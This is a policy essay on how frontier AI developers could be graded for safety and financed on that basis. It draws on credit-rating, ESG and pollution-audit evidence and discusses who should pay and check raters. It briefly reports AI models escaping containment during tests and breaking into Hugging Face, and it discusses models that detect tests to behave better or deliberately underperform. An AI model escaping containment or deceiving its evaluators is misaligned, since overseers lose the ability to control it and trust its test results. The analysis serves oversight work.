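These scores are so low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. But everything counted in the 54% is something an AI developer has already put in writing. The gap between the median score and what a company would get by copying the best of the others is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and copying would give 75%. In risk analysis, copying would give only 39%, because no company does well. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

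The Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the July 2026 edition, its staff sent nine companies 35 questions each and collected evidence about them on 37 indicators, including safety tests, whistleblowing policies, military contracts and lobbying. Seven outside reviewers then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, but each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

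| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

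The industry as a whole was weakest in "existential safety," which is how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

A lender could already use these grades, but the boundaries between them would matter a great deal. On the institute's scale a C+ is worth 2.3 points, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have reached 2.30 had two of them each graded it one step higher in a single domain, such as C+ instead of C. A lender that required a C+ would have rejected OpenAI over that difference without being able to find out, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

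Some of the indicators would also seem odd in a loan contract. They include whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These indicators suit the index's purpose, which the institute describes as creating reputational pressure, but a bank worried about stolen models would want different ones.

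### How weights decide who passes

To combine several scores into one, a rater has to decide how much each of them counts. Suppose Company A scores 80 for security and 40 for governance, while Company B scores 50 and 65. If w is the weight on security, then

total = w × security + (1 − w) × governance

With a pass mark of 60, the result depends entirely on w:

| Weights (security/governance) | Company A | Company B | Who passes |
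|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 68 | 54.5 | A |
| 40/60 | 56 | 59 | Neither |
| 30/70 | 52 | 60.5 | B |

Both companies are the same in every row. Company A passes if security counts for at least half of the rating, and Company B passes if it counts for a third or less. If security counts for more than a third but less than half, neither company passes, so neither can borrow.

Real scorecards have the same problem. SaferAI gives its four subject areas equal weight, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. If risk identification and risk analysis each counted for 30%, and risk treatment and governance each counted for 20%, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%. The Future of Life Institute gives equal weight to its six domains, including one on how openly companies share information. Without that domain, which is Google DeepMind's strongest, the company's average would fall from 2.01 to about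 1.8 or 1.9, and its grade from C to C-.

The institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. This allows experts to concentrate on what matters most at a particular company. But two reviewers may reach the same grade for different reasons, and a company that wants a better grade can't tell exactly what to fix.

Averages also let a strength offset an unrelated weakness. A company with excellent board minutes could score well despite an unsecured server, even though a thief needs only one way in. A rater can limit this by setting a minimum score for each area. With a minimum of 50, A would fail on governance whatever the weights, while B's result would still depend on its total. Larkfield's D could come from a similar rule that caps a company's grade at D if its strongest models run unmonitored. Such rules make a grade easier to explain but more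 sensitive to small changes, since a company that slips from 51 to 49 in one area can lose its funding.

### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree widely, as they do about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

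To find the reasons, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. Differences in how the agencies weighted the categories explained only 6% of the disagreement. Another 38% arose because the agencies covered different subjects, as when one counted a company's lobbying and another ignored it. The remaining 56% arose because they measured the same subject in different ways. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by how many workers take the company to court.

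If AI safety raters turn out to be similar, agreeing on weights would do little to bring their grades together. They would disagree more seriously about the underlying scores, such as whether Company A deserved its 80 for security. One rater might give 80 because the company had the right certificates, while another might give 35 because the people it hired to break in succeeded.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI safety rater could reduce it by having different people score security and governance without seeing each other's results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, which may mean that it is better, but a good general impression could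 also have raised its grades.

Two existing scorecards of AI developers disagree about Meta. SaferAI gave Meta's policy 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, rating Meta higher because it described in more detail how an attack might unfold and how it would watch for problems after release. AI Lab Watch, which covers more of what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's researchers point out that much of the difference comes from the two scorecards setting out to grade different things.

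Agreement between raters can also be misleading. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, but the institute built the safety-policy domain of its ratings around SaferAI's indicators and used some of SaferAI's evidence. Credit raters largely agreed on the mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

Credit raters have two advantages over safety raters. Berg and colleagues note that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, and that companies have had about a century to settle on common accounting rules. AI developers have no common way to report how many attempted thefts they stopped or how much internal use they monitor. Laws requiring them to publish comparable figures would probably bring safety grades closer together than any agreement on how to weight each measure would.

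Disagreement between raters weakens the incentive to improve, because a developer that gets a B from one rater and a D from another can't tell which changes its lenders will reward.

### Reply, publication and expiry

A developer should see the facts behind its grade before anyone else, because a rater can easily misread a log or miss a document. Larkfield might have two weeks to show that some of the missing 40% was in a second set of logs. It should not be able to bargain over the rater's judgements, such as how serious the gap is. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies, but its published method includes no stage at which they see their draft grades.

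The reply period can also hide problems. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix some of the problems auditors find before the results are published. These fixes improve safety, but a lender who read only that Larkfield monitors all internal use would not learn that it had failed to do so for two years. The rater could publish the original finding alongside the fix.

Public reports can't include everything, since a precise account of a weakness could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted version for the public and a full one for the company's board and executives, and sometimes for regulators. A lender could ask to see the full report under a confidentiality agreement. At a minimum, the lender would need the grade, the main reasons for it, the assurance level, and the cutoff date for the evidence.

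That date matters because grades become outdated quickly. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic may have been accurate, but it applies to a May 2025 policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's report criticises the new version for weakening a commitment to pause.

Brundage and colleagues propose that raters review matters that change slowly, such as who makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would watch for changes in how released models behave. Findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions stopped being true. If Larkfield's grade assumed that only 50 employees could use its strongest model, opening the model to 5,000 would end the grade that day, even if its expiry date was later.

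The loan contract would have to specify how to treat an expired grade. If it counted as a D, Larkfield could lose its funding because the rater was late. If the old grade counted indefinitely, Larkfield would have no reason to cooperate with a review that might lower its grade. A compromise would be to keep the old grade for 90 days, and for longer only if the rater confirmed that it had caused the delay.

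Comparing editions of a scorecard also requires care. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, xAI scored 1.23, nearly twice its score a year later. Over that year the institute added indicators, and for the 2026 edition it also added a reviewer. xAI had answered the survey before but did not answer it in 2026. Its safety work may have become worse, but missing evidence could explain some of the fall. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66, too small a change to mean anything.

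### Checking grades against accidents

Credit grades are good predictors of default. In S&P's records, well under 1% of companies rated BBB default within a year, compared with roughly a quarter of those rated CCC or lower. If the two rates were the same, investors would soon ignore the grades.

Severe accidents at AI developers are too rare for a similar check. If a developer has a yearly chance p of a severe accident, the chance of seeing none in n independent developer-years is

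P(no accidents) = (1 − p)^n

If the yearly risk is 1%, there is a 61% chance of a clean record over 50 developer-years, as in the earlier example of five developers with a D. If the risk is 3%, the chance is still 22%. A lender who had thought both risks equally likely would, after a clean record, put the chance that the lower one is right at about 74%, which is some progress but hardly enough to base a contract on.

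To rule out a 3% annual risk of an accident per developer with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need 99 developer-years without an accident, which would take the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index 11 years. Ruling out a 1% risk would take 299 developer-years, or about 33 years. The companies' models and methods would have changed greatly by then. Developers' risks also aren't independent, because many use similar training methods and the same open-source software. One flaw could affect several of them at once, so an accident-free record may be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

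Engineers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but AI risk models describe catastrophes that have not happened and that the models are meant to prevent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this difficulty and suggests several partial checks.

Smaller incidents are the obvious substitute because they are more common. Suppose that poorly graded developers have four security incidents a year and well-graded ones have two. With five developers in each group, the poorly graded group would have about 40 incidents over two years and the well-graded group about 20, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

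A company that looks harder for incidents finds more of them. If Larkfield has ten incidents in a year and its logs cover 60% of use, it will notice about six. A rival that has eight and notices all of them will look worse. Jackson and colleagues report that existing records have similar biases and often give little detail about what the AI system did. A rater would therefore have to grade how well each company detects incidents before it could learn much from its incident count.

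Incidents can be hard to interpret, as the summer of 2026 shows. On 7 July Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the new edition of the index, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had the best grades. OpenAI led on risk assessment and Anthropic led overall. Soon afterwards both companies admitted to that summer's break-ins, which became the best-known escapes.

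This doesn't show that the index ranked developers in reverse order of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the strongest models, which are the most able to break into other systems, and they run many tests of hacking skills. Developers with lower grades may have had escapes they didn't notice or disclose. But the index gave OpenAI credit for the breadth of its testing, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers keeping a model contained during testing, and a rater who added one now would be doing so only after an escape.

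Near misses are another source of evidence. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that pilots and air traffic controllers use to report mistakes that might have led to accidents. Participants in the workshop suggested a similar system for AI, run by a body outside government and industry. Developers would need some legal protection, because without it their lawyers would tell them not to report anything.

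Small incidents may have different causes from large ones, however. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly treated falling personal injury rates as a sign that its plants were under control. Measures that prevent slips and falls do little to prevent explosions. An AI developer could likewise reduce embarrassing chatbot answers every year without making its models any harder to steal.

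A rater can also test particular assumptions behind a grade, though not the grade as a whole. If it gives Larkfield a high mark for protecting its models, it could hire a separate team to try to steal one. If it claims that a model gives little help to inexperienced hackers, researchers could give the model to some beginners and not to others, and compare how far each group gets. Jackson and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

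The parts of a risk estimate can't always be combined simply. Suppose Larkfield has three safeguards against theft, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If a single stolen administrator password defeats all three, they could fail together 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat such factors as independent, which is rarely justified.

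A cheaper check is to repeat the rating. Two teams could examine Larkfield without seeing each other's work. If one gave a B and the other a D, lenders would know not to rely on either grade. If both gave a D, the grade would at least not depend on which team did the work, though both could have made the same mistake. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Statisticians usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The six ESG raters that Berg and colleagues studied reached 0.55. A safety rater could calculate alpha for its own teams before asking any bank to use its grades.

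Teams that disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what to do about it. One team might estimate a 0.5% yearly chance of theft at Larkfield and another 5%, but both might find that monitoring the 40% of internal use that is still unmonitored would reduce the risk more than anything else. A bank could make that monitoring a condition of the loan without knowing which estimate was more accurate.

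### When developers aim for the grade

Once financing depends on a grade, companies will try to raise their grades. This does no harm if they can do so only by becoming safer, so a rater has to check for easier ways to raise a grade without improving safety.

Policies are the easiest thing for a developer to improve without changing what it does. It could raise its score with SaferAI by changing "may" to "will" throughout, or by copying the best clauses from its competitors. In principle, it could reach 54% without hiring another security engineer. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they score whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could therefore earn marks for defining the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, even if it set that point so high that no model ever reached it.

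Companies can also break their safety commitments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although its policy had committed it to sharing the results. A rater can score companies on whether they kept the previous year's commitments. This requires evidence from inside the company, and it works best when the commitments are specific enough for the rater to tell whether they were kept.

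If developers know a rater's test questions, they can train a model to answer those safely and leave it dangerous in other ways. A rater could publish its standards but keep the questions secret and change them often. That would make the rating harder to game, but also harder for the developer and its lenders to check.

A single official method would give companies a fixed target. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage anyone from finding a better one. Several raters with different methods would be harder to fool at the same time, but they would produce the disagreements described above.

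An AI model's test results may be misleading even if the company doesn't intend them to be. The model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking task, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also do worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities. In either case, the rater would misjudge the model even with an accurate record of the test.

The car industry has had a deliberate version of this. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the gap by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

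An AI safety rater could do something similar by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its real work, with customers' names removed. If Larkfield's model refused 99% of dangerous requests in tests but only 90% in real use, the rater should base the score on the second figure. If nobody has used the model yet, there is no such sample, so the rater would have to make its tests as much like ordinary work as possible. It would also have to give more credit to safeguards that work however the model behaves, such as keeping the model on a network with no internet connection.

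## Who would pay the raters and who would check them

Unlike the testers Volkswagen deceived, a safety rater paid by the developer would have a reason to help the company it grades, because it could lose the client by giving a harsh grade. Most credit raters have been paid this way, under a model called issuer-pays, since the early 1970s. Their record shows how grades can drift upwards, sometimes without any rater lying.

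### Shopping for a grade

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp model raters who are honest but make random mistakes. The issuer gets ratings from several of them and publishes only the highest. Each rating is right on average, but the published one is too high because it comes from the rater whose mistake helped the issuer most.

Suppose Larkfield deserves a score of 60 out of 100, and its lenders require 65. Raters' errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of either 5 or 10 points:

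| Raters asked | Average published score (errors of 5) | Chance of reaching 65 | Average published score (errors of 10) | Chance of reaching 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 16% | 60 | 31% |
| 2 | 62.8 | 29% | 65.6 | 52% |
| 3 | 64.2 | 40% | 68.5 | 67% |

Larkfield gains more from shopping for ratings when raters make bigger mistakes. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expect the problem to grow as the things being rated become more complex. If safety raters disagreed as much as ESG raters do, developers would gain far more from shopping than issuers of ordinary corporate bonds do, because credit agencies nearly always agree on those bonds.

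Lenders could correct for this if they knew how many raters Larkfield had asked. With three raters and errors of 10 points, they would subtract 8.5 points from the published score. In the model, investors don't make this correction. A loan contract could avoid the problem by requiring Larkfield to name its rater before the assessment starts and publish the score, whatever it is.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, adds raters who may lie. The issuer pays only if it uses the rating, so a rater that gives a bad grade may earn nothing. A rater caught inflating loses future business. In simplified form, it inflates the grade if

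fee > chance of being caught × future profits lost

Suppose a rater can earn a $3 million fee by lying, has $40 million of future profits to protect, and has a 10% chance of being caught. Lying would cost it an expected $4 million, more than the fee, so it tells the truth. If a competitor takes half its future business, the expected cost falls to $2 million, and the rater lies. In the model, competition also lets the issuer go to another rater, so two raters can serve investors worse than one.

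Bolton and his co-authors expect more ratings inflation in booms, when few investments fail and expose the rater, and when many investors take ratings at face value. A safety rater would face something like boom conditions all the time, since even a careless developer will probably go years without a severe accident. If the rater in the example had a 1% chance of being caught lying, its expected loss from being caught would be only $400,000.

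An earlier version of their paper recommends that issuers pay in advance, whatever the grade, and publish every rating they commission. Larkfield would then pay as much for a D as for a B and could not hide the D. But it could still choose a more lenient rater the following year.

### What happened when issuers began to pay

Moody's and S&P originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the rating manuals without paying.

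For about four years, therefore, the two agencies rated the same bonds but charged different parties. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), compares their ratings of about 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds that were likely to earn S&P larger fees or were issued by weaker companies.

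This is the clearest evidence that the payer affects the grade, because the comparison with Moody's controls for other changes in 1974. It doesn't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh before, or it may have learned more about companies once they became its clients and would talk to it.

Evidence on competition is more mixed. Fitch's share of corporate ratings grew from about a tenth in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch's share grew more with those where it grew less. They estimated that a typical increase in Fitch's share raised ratings by a tenth to a half of a notch. The ratings also became worse at predicting default, which is harder to explain as a correction of ratings that had been too harsh.

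Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) re-examined the question and found no sign that Fitch caused the change. They argue that Fitch grew fastest in industries that differed in other ways. A new agency can even raise standards. When S&P began to rate insurers that had previously relied on the agency A.M. Best, it required stronger finances for a similar grade, and better-than-average insurers sought its rating to prove their strength (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012). A new safety rater might also raise standards if careful developers wanted to distinguish themselves.

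The worst failures involved complex securities. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt cut into slices with different levels of risk. A leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its own main model allowed. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's standard for AA. The deals whose AAA slices were enlarged the most later suffered more severe downgrades.

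Asking for two ratings might not protect a lender. In a later study with Jordan Nickerson, Griffin and Tang found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one rating. The agencies appear to have loosened their standards to match each other. Agreement between two safety raters would likewise give a bank little assurance if both wanted to keep the same client.

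### When reputation is enough

A rater known for selling good grades would lose its business, so concern for its reputation should restrain it. This often seems to hold for ordinary corporate bonds. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) found little evidence that agencies delayed downgrades to protect their clients. A big agency has thousands of clients, and investors can soon see which companies defaulted.

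Rating $50 billion of Anthropic's bonds would earn S&P $12 million at the 2.4 basis points it once charged a large existing client. That is less than 0.3% of the more than $4 billion its ratings business earns a year. A safety rater with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left. In a model by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet (2009), reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, and a safety rater might have no such income.

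A long client list does not always protect the public either. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, together well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm had good reason to protect its reputation, but the partners who handled Enron depended on that one client.

A rater that the issuer doesn't pay can help improve the ratings of those the issuer does pay. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover the same companies. The *AI Safety Index* could have a similar effect on paid safety raters, since they would have to explain giving a B to a company with a failing grade on the index.

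### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that changed who paid the auditors. Each year, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution board.

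The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

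- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was higher than most plants had been paying.
- Engineers returned unannounced to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they told the truth about plants in the new system while still passing plants that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors.

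The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Accurate reports alone would support premise 4, that a grade tracks actual safety. The fall in pollution is also relevant to premise 5, because plants that could no longer buy a good report changed what they did.

They had a strong reason to, because the reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it used those powers mainly against extreme polluters. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Average emissions hardly changed, partly because the extra inspections mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish. Similarly, an accurate D rating for Larkfield would change little if its lenders ignored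 it or added only 5 basis points to the interest rate on its loan.

The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, and it would be harder to copy with AI developers than with factories. An engineer with a probe can repeat a smoke measurement in an afternoon, whereas two competent, honest teams could spend months at Larkfield and still disagree. Gujarat also had plenty of qualified auditors. With only four or five capable raters for frontier AI, random assignment would often send Larkfield the same firms, some of which would already have worked for it.

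The US nearly adopted a similar system for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's amendment to have a board assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Gujarat did change its audit rules after the experiment and has assigned auditors at random since 2015.

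### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping". They list several other possible payers but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

| Payer | Why it might want an accurate grade | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A trusted grade could win it customers and cheaper loans | It chooses a lenient rater |
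| Investors and lenders | They have money at risk | Each waits for another to pay |
| Insurer | It pays claims if the grade is too generous | It ignores harm above the policy limit |
| Industry levy | Careful developers gain if the grades expose careless ones | Large developers control the body that spends it |
| Philanthropy | The donor wants fewer accidents | The donor's interests or investments influence the work |
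| State | It answers for public safety | Officials favour or punish particular companies |

If investors paid the rater, it would no longer have a reason to please the developer. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that this could also destroy the market for ratings, because a grade is useful only if many people know it, and people who already know it don't need to buy it. A syndicate of sixteen banks could split a rater's $3 million bill, at less than $200,000 each, and keep the report to itself, but then other lenders and the public would learn nothing. Investors also have conflicts of interest, since a fund that already owns Larkfield's bonds would not want Larkfield downgraded.

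Gabriel Weil argues for using insurers in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He criticises schemes like Dean Ball's, in which the developer chooses and pays its own licensed verifier. Ball relies on the government to revoke lax verifiers' licences, but Weil replies that a government able to second-guess technical judgements would have little need to outsource them. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

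Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that it built its reputation while it was accountable to them. He thinks manufacturers' money does little harm today because the people a faulty toaster would burn are usually its buyers. A stolen AI model may harm people who were never its developer's customers, so buyers have less reason to insist on an honest test.

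He would therefore make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurer choose the rater. An insurer that paid for a generous grade would lose money on claims. The insurer would also keep monitoring the developer after the policy began, and a major change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights, would prompt a new assessment.

Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a loss would be too large for it to pay. He would add public oversight for such losses, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. He also argues that the same precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both small and extreme risks. That is probably true of model theft, but it is less clear for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great harm, because the insurer would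 find no warning signs in earlier, smaller claims.

A levy would resemble the pool in Gujarat. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace, so a 0.1% levy on their revenue would raise about $108 million. That would more than cover thorough yearly assessments of nine developers, which would cost $45 million at $5 million each.

Deciding who controls the money is harder. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers, is funded largely by their fees, and is supervised by the SEC. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. If the three companies appointed its board, the body could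 choose criteria that suited them even if it assigned raters at random, and start-ups would have good reason to object.

Governments already pay for some testing. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. The institute doesn't have to worry about losing a client. But a government may be a developer's customer or political opponent, and it may want a national company to succeed.

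### Evaluators in 2026

The organisations best placed to become raters are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist bodies assessing frontier AI employ only a few hundred people full-time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, is a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff that measures what AI systems can do on their own. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

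METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to models and tokens, the units they use to charge for model use.

A rater that refuses a company's fee still depends on the company for internal access, and may soften a report to keep that access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

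The Hugging Face investigation was also brief. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators, two from METR and one from another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Nobody had paid the investigators to go easy on OpenAI, but they had very little time to examine so much evidence.

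A rater also depends on the developer's employees being willing to talk to it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, had worked closely on the METR investigation. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

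Outsiders can't tell which version is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a careful rater would want it to. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who saw them may now say less to the next evaluator. A contract for a safety rating could name people at the rater whom any employee may talk to, and list the few subjects that are off limits.

Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations:

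| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
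| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to interview staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

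Some of the terms would be worth copying in a rating contract. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays for computing and equipment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and may ask for redactions, but Transluce will say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, thezvi reports. A bank could treat a long list of refusals as a bad sign, but it could not learn anything about the internal models that earned Larkfield its D.

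Goodfire's position is the most awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A rater that hopes for such an offer from a developer could lose far more than its fee by giving that developer a harsh report.

Anthropic is instead paying its outside evaluator directly. Staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic said the payment was necessary because the work was urgent, but wrote on its blog that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", CNBC reports. Anthropic and Accenture also formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies, and Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 staff to use it.

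Banks can put pressure on raters too, as the lobbying for investment-grade credit ratings shows. They earn fees when they sell bonds, so they gain if an agency is generous. The companies were reportedly lobbying S&P for a BBB- as well. Such lobbying is normal, and an agency can learn from it if the bankers bring new figures. The three big agencies' silence on Anthropic in late November may mean that they resisted or only that they were still working. If lenders relied on safety grades, the same bankers would have reason to lobby the safety rater.

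### Accreditation and registers

The White House accord asks developers to use outside assessors but doesn't say who qualifies or what counts as independence. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments, and one might even hire the firm that had designed its safeguards. (Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules.)

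Accreditation is meant to keep out raters who lack skill or have obvious conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm endorsed to test for cyberattacks would need another endorsement to judge biological risks. They also want standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods when people move between raters and developers.

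Accreditation can check that a rater is competent, but it can't ensure that the rater inspects thoroughly. TÜV Rheinland, a certifier approved under European rules, inspected the French breast-implant maker PIP for more than a decade. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Because TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, PIP could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010 after an unannounced visit.

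A public register would require even less of raters. AB 1405, one of the two bills that California's governor signed in September 2026, creates a state register of AI auditors. The bill as first proposed also included a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Lenders could then find out who a rater is and whether anyone has complained, which would help them avoid sham firms. The register would do little about a respected firm that rates its biggest client slightly too generously, because no outsider would have a complaint to make.

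### Inspecting and repeating the work

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board visits the largest audit firms every year, reads the files on selected audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, run as a non-profit, with standards that the government must approve.

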